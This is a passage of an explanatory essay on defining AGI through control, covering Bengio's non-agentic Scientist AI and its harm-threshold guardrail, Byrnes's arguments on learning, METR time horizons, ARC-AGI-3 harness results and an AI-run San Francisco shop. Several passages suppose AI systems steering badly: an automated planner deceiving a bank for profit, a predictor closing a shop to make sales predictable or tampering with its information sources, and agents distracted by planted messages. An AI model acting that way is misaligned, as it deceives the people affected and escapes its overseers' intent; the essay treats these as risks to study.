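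The 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. For example, if the share were one in a billion and training increased it at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are hypothetical. The paper argues, but does not prove, that the real ones are small, mainly because the harms it considers would require many coordinated errors, which would rarely occur by accident.

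Much of the system has yet to be built. The 2026 paper gives requirements for converting the sources but no complete algorithm. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero will use the C$300 million for the next phase of its work.

### A perfect forecaster

Suppose a shopkeeper's main supplier has gone bankrupt, and she can consult a forecaster that always gives the right probability for the evidence available. She asks how likely the shop is to make a profit this year if she signs with supplier A, signs with supplier B, or stops selling the product. The answers are 60, 75 and 40 per cent, and she signs with B.

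She has to ask what her choice would cause, not just what usually accompanies it. Shops that hold closing-down sales usually close, but the sale is seldom the cause. Bengio and colleagues intend their 2026 predictor to answer questions about the effects of an intervention. Such a question would treat the sale as imposed from outside, rather than as evidence that the shop was already closing.

The shopkeeper did most of the steering here. She noticed the problem, chose the goal, listed the options, picked the one with the highest probability, and signed the contract. The forecaster predicted where each option would lead. The same forecaster could help her if she wanted to close without debts instead. If supplier B became unreliable, the forecaster's answers would change only because the facts had changed.

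Someone with many decisions to make can't ask a forecaster about every possible plan, so she would probably prefer to ask an open question, such as which plan gives the best chance of a profit. The forecaster then has to search through the plans as well as predict their results. The person asking still chooses the goal and can reject the plan, but she may not understand the purpose of every step. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, because selecting plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward.

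Even a simple forecast can involve a choice. Suppose a bank will lend to a shop only if the forecast is good. The shop might then have a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the forecaster says 90 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance if the forecaster says 10 per cent. Both forecasts would be correct, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy, and choosing on any other basis steers the outcome. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence. This removes the choice, but the bank still doesn't learn what will happen once it has read the forecast. The 2026 paper proposes that the surrounding software choose between such forecasts using explicit rules that people can inspect.

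A short program could take the shopkeeper's place. Each morning, it would give the forecaster the latest records, including the results of the previous day's orders, request the plan most likely to make a profit, and place the new orders. The 2025 paper warns that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way, even without meaning to.

The forecaster hasn't changed, but the forecaster and the program together now steer. They would replace a bankrupt supplier without being asked, and they would pursue a different goal if given one. If this worked in enough situations, the combined system would meet the control definition. Its goal would also be written in a line of code that people could read and change, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a trained network. But nobody would check each plan. If the plan with the best chance of a profit involved deceiving the bank,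 the shopkeeper might refuse it, but a program that only compared chances of profit would carry it out.

Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a software agent proposes installing a patch, and a predictor like this could forecast the consequences first. In the 2026 design, the system compares the probability of harm if it gives an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if giving it would increase the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen threshold. For example, raising the probability from 1 to 5 per cent increases the log-odds by about 1.65. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety argument covers the predictor but not the agents that people might build around it.

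### Do hard predictions need experiments?

A real forecaster would have to get its knowledge from somewhere, so Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the need for experiments applies. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book, replies that this need doesn't make prediction the same as steering, because "it simply means nonagentic systems can't make certain predictions". A weather model would be more accurate if it could run experiments, but it still wouldn't control the weather. Similarly, an economist can understand markets without directing them.

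The reply is right that being unable to predict something doesn't give a system a goal. People can also run the experiments for it. In the 2025 plan for Scientist AI, they would carry out experiments that the system suggested according to how much each was expected to reduce uncertainty about its theories. If the theory about roadworks had a probability of 70 per cent and the theory about a rival 30 per cent, an experiment certain to show which was right would reduce the uncertainty by 0.88 bits, while one with the same expected result under both theories wouldn't reduce it at all.

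Choosing experiments for what they will reveal is already steering, although only toward information. Bengio and colleagues see a danger in this and say that designers must prevent the system from tampering with its sources of information. They also warn that a system that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. For example, a system that forecasts a shop's sales could make them easier to predict by closing the shop.

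Reason doesn't answer the other part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that choosing what to think about is also steering. The 2026 design has a component for this, the Explainer, which proposes statements for the system to consider before it answers. Developers would train it to improve accuracy on the fixed data, so it would steer toward better answers rather than toward a state of the world. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that good prediction involves some steering, but it doesn't follow that a good predictor must have goals for the world. The 2026 paper accepts that a trained network might still develop such goals internally, but argues that dangerous cases would be rare. Nobody has yet tested that claim on a full system.

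Reason is less convincing about language models, which it describes as "prediction without steering". It says that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan rely on traditional, interpretable techniques. This overlooks training that rewards models for how people respond to their answers, which can produce goal-directed behaviour inside the network. The review's point about definitions is better. If intelligence includes steering by definition, showing that a system predicts well doesn't show that it is intelligent in that sense, or that it will try to shape the world.

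A system could therefore meet a capability definition of AGI without pursuing goals in the world, as the perfect forecaster would if the tasks consisted of answering questions. Control requires a goal, but a person or a line of code can supply it. The practical objection to goal-free systems is that they might lose out to competitors that can act. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or openly inspectable software can do the acting while the predictor remains without goals. Under their proposal, the system that people use could therefore still have goals, even though the trained network would not.

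## Does the inner algorithm matter, or only what the system brings about?

Suppose two AI systems have each run a shop at a profit for a year. One learned how shops operate while running its own. The other had been trained on so many accounts of shopkeeping that every problem resembled one it had already seen. Anyone who judges only by results has to rate them equally for now. But a control definition also covers situations nobody has tried, and the two systems might perform very differently in a kind of business that doesn't exist yet. Testers can't try every situation, so some people who define AGI by control examine the algorithm to predict whether a system would succeed in the untested ones.

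### The billion-dollar company

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AGI doesn't exist yet, because no AI system is close to being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Language models can do parts of this work, but people have to assign the parts and keep the project on track. He compares this dependence on people to a world where humans could run companies only if angels kept stepping in.

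Byrnes views general intelligence as the ability to figure out things one doesn't already know. A person learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without anyone redesigning her brain. He expects a single AGI design to learn any job the same way, so he thinks economists are wrong to assume that someone will have to adapt it to each industry.

One commenter called the company test "insane" as a standard for AGI, since very few people could build such a company, and those who can need years. Byrnes replied that he had meant it as an example, not a definition. He had picked something obviously beyond current systems for readers who look at Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and can't imagine what a model that answered them all would have left to achieve. The commenter agreed that AGI should be able to figure things out,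 but pointed out that people vary enormously in this ability. A genius who had read an explanation of basic calculus might work out how to solve differential equations, while most people would not. The commenter thought the best models were already within the human range and improving quickly.

Byrnes's reply is fair, but it means we would learn very little about a system that failed the test, because nearly everyone would fail. We would learn a lot from a pass, unless luck or a rich backer explained it. The standard is also less absurd for a system that can run many copies of itself, since groups of people do build such companies. Running an ordinary shop for a year would test much the same ability at a level many people could pass.

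### The exact algorithm and its approximations

Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used brains of this same design to invent farming, science and rockets. He gives most of the credit to the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, though nobody knows how the algorithm works.

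The brain shows that at least one fairly compact algorithm can produce general intelligence. It doesn't show that there is only one, or that language models can't get the same results in another way. Byrnes says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he believes they can't, but he doesn't argue for it there.

In another online exchange, one participant compared AI systems that only approximate general intelligence to Taylor polynomials, simple formulas that closely match a more complicated function near a chosen point. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x near zero. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.4792, close to the true value of 0.4794, but at x = 3 it gives −1.5, when the true value is 0.14. Someone who tried only small values of x could easily think the two functions were the same.

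This participant expected approximations to need far more computing power than the real algorithm, and to be brilliant at some problems but worse than a toddler at others. The approximations might also need a true general intelligence to lead them into new fields. Some might act coherently for a thousand years but randomly after a million. The participant accepted that such a system might still be able to destroy humanity.

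The other participant was willing to call any software AGI if it could cause human extinction even when people tried to prevent it. On this view, the effects matter most, and "general intelligence" may not be a single thing, because there are many algorithms for thinking and they differ in many ways. A third person objected that a program for steering an asteroid into the Earth might meet this standard without being AGI.

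A control definition can exclude the asteroid program without referring to its inner algorithm. The program can steer toward only one outcome, so it lacks breadth, as a chess engine does. But we can't tell how a system will do in an unfamiliar situation just from knowing that it has coped with a thousand others. The distinction between the exact algorithm and its approximations is meant to help us predict this.

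Another participant suggested that many approximations might eventually improve themselves into the real thing or build it, which would make the distinction matter less. People, for example, make noisy decisions, but in mathematics and engineering they can keep checking their work until they are almost certain of it.

### Learning on the job

Byrnes's case against language models is mainly about learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A typical language model doesn't have this ability, and by default remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. A harness can store notes, but Byrnes thinks notes preserve information without building new understanding. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he writes that no set of notes could replace the twenty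 years that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert. He also imagines sealing a large group of geniuses in a data centre for a century. If they were people, they would come out with entirely new sciences, but he doesn't think language models would.

His explanation starts from how the models work. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and then usually freeze them. After that, the model can get new information only from the text it is given. It produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps per token.

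Byrnes proposes training a model on data that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, then letting it read linear algebra textbooks and asking it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail however long it reasoned, because the ideas build on one another and the model would process all of them as if for the first time on every pass. A student would also start out confused, but her brain would change as she studied, and after a few weeks the same sentences would make sense. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

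A commenter replied that the model's written reasoning carries results from one pass to the next. If the model worked out what a matrix is and wrote down a good explanation, later passes could start from there, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it could use well. Byrnes answered that these notes would only amount to another textbook, and that no textbook could make the subject clear in one pass. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the experiment but thought larger ones could plausibly succeed. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, because models already know the relevant fields.

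Byrnes is right that a single pass has a limit, but he hasn't proved that no explanation could be good enough. Developers could also write software that keeps retraining the weights on new experience. Byrnes would attribute any resulting learning to the retraining software, not to imitation. That distinction matters for his argument, but it makes no difference to the shop because the retraining software would be part of the system that runs it.

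In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he expects language models to do well where people have already supplied the concepts or where software can check the answers, and best where both are true, as in debugging. He expects them to struggle with sprawling private codebases that resemble nothing in their training data, and with fields that nobody has invented yet.

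### A jump or a slope

Byrnes expects someone to discover a brain-like algorithm that improves very suddenly. He thinks that once it does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two calendar years, and possibly almost no time. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system.

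Language models became useful early because they copy what people have written, but he thinks this limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would have to reach human level without copying anyone, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, but nothing in particular would stop it from improving past that level.

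In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter argued that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters, so it would continue existing trends instead of breaking them. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research. The commenter added that a 30-page guide could also explain the core of today's language models, yet they took many years to develop.

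The commenter also used Go to estimate how quickly an AI system moves through the human range. Ten times more computing power seems to have raised AlphaZero's strength by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing strength. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which the commenter thought would take roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI systems in general, the commenter expected a tenfold increase to add only 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top human experts. If that rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times more computing power.

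Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that anyone would find a much better algorithm in the next five or ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without discovering its central algorithm, if it has one. Byrnes thinks 5 to 25 years is likely, but he doesn't claim to know.

If Byrnes is right, language models' benchmark scores are almost useless for predicting when the jump will come or how large it will be. Even tests of the new system could be misleading, because it might fail at something and then learn it within days. If his critics are right, past trends are a much better guide.

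The participant who made the Taylor polynomial comparison suggested watching METR's time horizons. If language models are acquiring the general skills that people have, the horizon should eventually grow faster than its current exponential trend. If they are only approximating those skills, it may stay on that trend as long as developers keep increasing computing power and data at the same rate. This is hard to check now because METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faster growth could also have other causes, such as AI tools speeding up research.

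### How the predictions have held up

In June 2025, Byrnes wrote that we would probably find out "quite soon" whether language models could reach superintelligence. A year later he still thought they would never be able to figure things out over long periods as people do. But in the comments on his 2026 essay about imitation, he said this was hard to turn into concrete predictions. He was confident that language models couldn't wipe out humanity, advance science by centuries and colonize the galaxy. He was less sure that they couldn't wipe out humanity if they didn't have to survive afterwards. These predictions are much harder to check than the company test, which has itself had little time to produce results, since even successful founders need years.

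That essay responds to the growth of reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer. Byrnes accepts that this training makes models much more useful but argues that most of their ability still comes from imitating people. In an example with made-up numbers, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1 per cent, a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 per cent, a gain of only 10 more. A shop owner would still care a lot about those last 10 bits, because a manager that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useless to her.

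A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues challenges this account. It reports that reinforcement learning let models solve problems that the original models never solved, however many attempts they had. Byrnes doubts that the solutions were new in kind. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It will practically never succeed. If training raises that figure to 95 per cent, the model will succeed about 36 per cent of the time without having learned any new kind of step. This may well be the right explanation, but under a control definition the system has gained control either way, because it now solves problems it used to fail.

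Byrnes reads the mathematical results of 2026 in a similar way. AlphaZero overtook centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. Language models, by contrast, have absorbed the mathematics that people built and added a little to it, and mathematicians with the right background can quickly follow the new proofs. He was thinking mainly of a result on the unit distance conjecture. He understood that the developers hadn't released the model's reasoning in some other cases, such as the Jacobian conjecture.

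One commenter pointed out that mathematicians also make discoveries by rearranging familiar ideas around one small new one. Byrnes thought this was true only of small advances, and measured the models against the two centuries of work that took number theory from its beginnings to the Langlands program, a large set of modern conjectures. But hardly any individual mathematician would meet this standard, which is the same problem as with the billion-dollar company. The results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. They don't show whether a model could build a new field.

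A similar dispute concerns programming tasks that take people eight hours. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about continual learning worried that his argument would have ruled these out ten years ago, since they involve learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century day and night, could do the tasks without learning anything new. That may be true, but one could give the same explanation for almost any success after the fact. The claim is only informative if its defenders say beforehand which tasks would require real learning.

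Some people sympathetic to Byrnes's view have become less sure of it. The participant who made the Taylor polynomial comparison said that their intuitions about agents had stopped working around the time of GPT-3.5. Another reader, who had long argued that models with frozen weights could not learn enough, admitted that this view had made their predictions worse. They now weakly favoured betting that small changes, such as regularly training models on their own reasoning, would be enough. But Byrnes defended his original position in a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026. He argued that language models improve gradually largely because they depend on data and computing power, so their progress doesn't show that a brain-like system would improve gradually too.

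### What would change the picture

The linear algebra experiment would be the most direct test of Byrnes's claim about learning. If a model with frozen weights solved problems well beyond its textbooks, his argument about single passes would be wrong. If ever larger models kept failing, the argument would look much stronger. Testers could run a cheaper version by putting a system in charge of a simulated business with rules unlike any real one, then comparing its decisions in the first and twelfth months on equally difficult problems. If the system soon stopped improving, that would suggest it was only approximating learning and had reached its limits. Continued improvement that built on earlier lessons would suggest real learning.

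Byrnes's claim about a jump would be right if an obscure algorithm from a small group overtook language models within two years of first looking promising, using little computing power. A new algorithm that spent several years as a useful but mediocre part of larger systems would count against the claim. No jump has happened yet, but that is only weak evidence against it, because his range of dates runs to about 2050.

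It is harder to test whether general intelligence has one correct algorithm. If several systems with very different designs were equally good at unfamiliar work, there would be little reason to call one exact and the others approximations. But if each succeeded only after its developers added the same learning procedure, that procedure would be a good candidate for the core Byrnes is looking for.

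## How far do current AI systems steer outcomes over long periods?

To study how far AI systems steer outcomes over long periods, researchers compare them with people on tasks of increasing length, have them play games without instructions, check whether they use the abilities they have, and let them run real businesses. Only the businesses closely resemble the shop in earlier sections, but they are also the hardest to learn from because nobody can rerun the same year with a different manager.

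### Measuring tasks in human time

Richard Ngo suggested treating AGI as a matter of degree in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts who are given time t on most cognitive tasks. A 1-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognizing objects and answering trivia questions.

METR's time horizons also use human working time as the scale, but they cover a much narrower range of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. The current version, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. If one person needs one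 hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* said the result reinforced a growing sense that AI systems were becoming more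 autonomous.

The warning is there because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that few of the tasks are very long, and that for many of those METR had to guess how long a person would take. As a result, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when horizons are long. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

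Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

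A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated program can count as one long task, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

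Running a shop includes short, repeated tasks, such as reordering milk every Monday. But it also includes tasks like replacing a bankrupt supplier, which may depend on what the manager promised other suppliers months before. So we can't work out from a 16-hour horizon how many days a system would keep the shop open.

### What a 16-hour horizon implies

No owner would hire a manager who succeeds half the time, so we need to know how quickly success becomes more likely on shorter tasks and less likely on longer ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

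S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so h is the agent's half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives a reason to expect this pattern, which is that a task may consist of many steps, any of which could end the attempt.

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 16 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 5.2 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart at only 4 hours. The half-life model also implies that Mythos Preview would complete just 0.07 per cent of tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours, or 10.4 half-lives.

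Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a formula with one more number in it:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model he examined and usually about 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. METR's curve has a third shape, in which the odds of success depend on a power of the task's length. If a curve of this kind passes through 80 per cent at 4 hours and 50 per cent at 16 hours, the odds of success are 16/t, where t is the task's length in hours.

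The following table shows what each formula implies for a system with a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours.

| Assumption | Task length for 99% success | Task length for 80% success | Success on a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 14 minutes | 5.2 hours | 0.07% |
| Falling rate, k = 0.6 (typical agent) | 50 seconds | 2.4 hours | 6% |
| Falling rate, k = 0.37 (people) | Under 1 second | 45 minutes | 19% |
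| Odds of 16/t | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 9% |

All four agree at 16 hours, but their estimates for a month-long task differ by a factor of more than 200. METR has too few tasks of that length to show which estimate is right. Ord notes that METR's kind of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, though he slightly prefers Hamilton's on general grounds. He calls the horizons for 99 per cent success "deeply uncertain", and adds that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

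The failure rate may fall because agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent tests its program, finds an error and fixes it, that error doesn't end the attempt. The example of the two shop managers in the fourth section, who made mistakes equally often but repaired different shares of them, shows how much this can matter over a year.

Another possible reason is that some tasks are harder for the agent than others, whatever their length. Suppose an agent can do half of all tasks at any length and always fails the other half within an hour. After the first hour, only the tasks it can do are left, so its failure rate falls to zero even though it never repairs a mistake. METR's results suggest that this is part of the explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on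 the rest.

An agent that repairs its mistakes might run a shop indefinitely. But if an agent can't do certain kinds of task at all, several good months give the shop's owner little assurance, because the shop will eventually need one of those tasks done.

### Messier work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR has acknowledged. None of the original tasks involved cooperating or competing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. Running a shop, by contrast, involves dealing with suppliers and rivals, managing limited cash, and paying rent. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

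METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in time horizons across self-driving, computer use and other kinds of task, though using less reliable data. The length of the horizons differed between fields, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

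AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research work rather than from tasks designed as tests. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them.

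These figures also fit a falling failure rate. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about three and six hours, a constant rate that gives 46 per cent for the first would give 0.46², or 21 per cent, for the second. OpenAI's agents managed 35 per cent. (The longer tasks may also have been of a different kind.)

Naam uses the same company data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates that extend METR's trend to newer models are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

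Much of this gap probably comes from how METR times people. The professionals it pays are new to each task, and Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as four hours long might then take an insider 24 minutes, which isn't far from the 16 minutes at OpenAI. Even after a tenfold correction, Naam's gaps would still be about three- or fourfold. His figures are also the better guide for an owner who wants to replace an experienced manager, because that manager already knows the shop.

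METR has since tried to test judgment directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's capability tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

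Reinforcement learning offers a plausible explanation. It has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. A shop's success is easy to measure but slow to appear. A manager who drops a product line in February may not know until summer whether that was wise.

### Games without instructions

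ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based puzzle games without instructions to test whether a system can cope with something it has never seen. People can solve all the games. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what counts as winning, and plan how to win. These abilities are closer to steering than those tested by a written exam.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI-designed features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

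| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the last row. Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's preferred harness with no extra reasoning than in the standard one with maximum reasoning. So Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games. In the standard harness, it seems to have failed largely because it lost track of what it had worked out, or wrote notes that left out something it later needed.

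The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still a large improvement. OpenAI had made the same point about Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI kept its reasoning and compressed its conversations.

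The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. But the control definition counts the harness as part of the system, so the Provider Adapter score is more relevant to that definition. A game is short compared with a year in a shop, though, so the score can't show whether compressed records would still contain the right details after eleven months.

Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence that it did not win by trying everything, which the second section's measures of optimization power would not have shown. In a separate trial, Astra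 could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it built separate tools for finding routes, handling combat and predicting the guards' patrols.

ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. An action that works once will work again in the same position, whereas customers may respond differently to the same action. Each game also has one correct goal that the player must discover, while the control definition is about whether a system can pursue many different goals that someone gives it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* to be more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways.

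### Using the abilities they have

A system can fail at a long task because it lacks a necessary skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate these explanations. It defines goal-directedness relative to a model's abilities, so a weak model that uses all of its ability to pursue a goal scores higher than a strong model that uses only half. This differs from maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure in the third section, which gives a system that can't affect the outcome a score of zero even if it uses all of its ability.

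Suppose a model gets accurate quotes from suppliers 90 per cent of the time when that is its whole task, and picks the best quote 90 per cent of the time when given accurate ones. If it uses both abilities when asked to find the best supplier, it should succeed about 81 per cent of the time. If it succeeds only half the time, perhaps because it stops after the first two quotes, it isn't fully using its abilities.

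Everitt and colleagues evaluated models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed. But combining two abilities is arguably itself an ability, so a model that stops after two quotes may have lost track of the plan rather than been unwilling to continue. The result is the same for the owner, but the remedy is different. Better instructions might fix a lack of effort, while a model that loses track needs better memory.

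These results are from early 2025, so they can't be applied to the models of late 2026 without new tests. A more recent paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), examines how to tell a lack of skill from a lack of direction. The researchers first gave a language-model agent ordinary tests of ability. They then altered its surroundings in controlled ways, some of which left the task exactly as hard as before. They also searched the network for information about the goal using probes, simple programs that try to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity.

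The agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that didn't affect the difficulty, as one would expect of a system that pursues a goal rather than just repeating a familiar sequence of moves. But irrelevant features of the environment that looked like goals could distract it. A supplier's message marked "urgent target" might have a similar effect on an AI managing a shop. Such distractions would do little harm in a ten-minute test, but over a year the AI would receive thousands of messages, some from senders who want to distract it.

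### A shop run by an AI

The company Andon Labs has gone furthest in letting AI run real businesses. It began with Project Vend, a trial in which AI ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the idea as letting an AI agent run a business with no human input. Within about a year, Andon had moved on to shops and cafes.

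One of them, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. This closely resembles the imagined shop in the first section. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

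Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The orders are the more worrying mistake because they use up cash that the shop may need later. In METR's tasks, a wasteful step usually loses an agent only time.

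The shop's profit or loss will be hard to interpret. Many new shops lose money at first under human managers, so an early loss wouldn't show that Luna is worse than a person. A profit wouldn't show much either, because some customers may visit only because they are curious about a shop run by AI. The result also depends partly on people, since the founders chose the premises and the staff can notice things that Luna can't, such as a smell from the fridge. To measure Luna's contribution, Andon would need comparison shops like those described in the second section.

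Axel Backlund, one of the founders, says in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they want "to understand how AI models behave" in situations they expect to become common. This matters more to them than measuring Luna's skill as a manager. A bad order is as informative to them as a good one, so Andon's decision to open more shops is weak evidence that the first ones did well.

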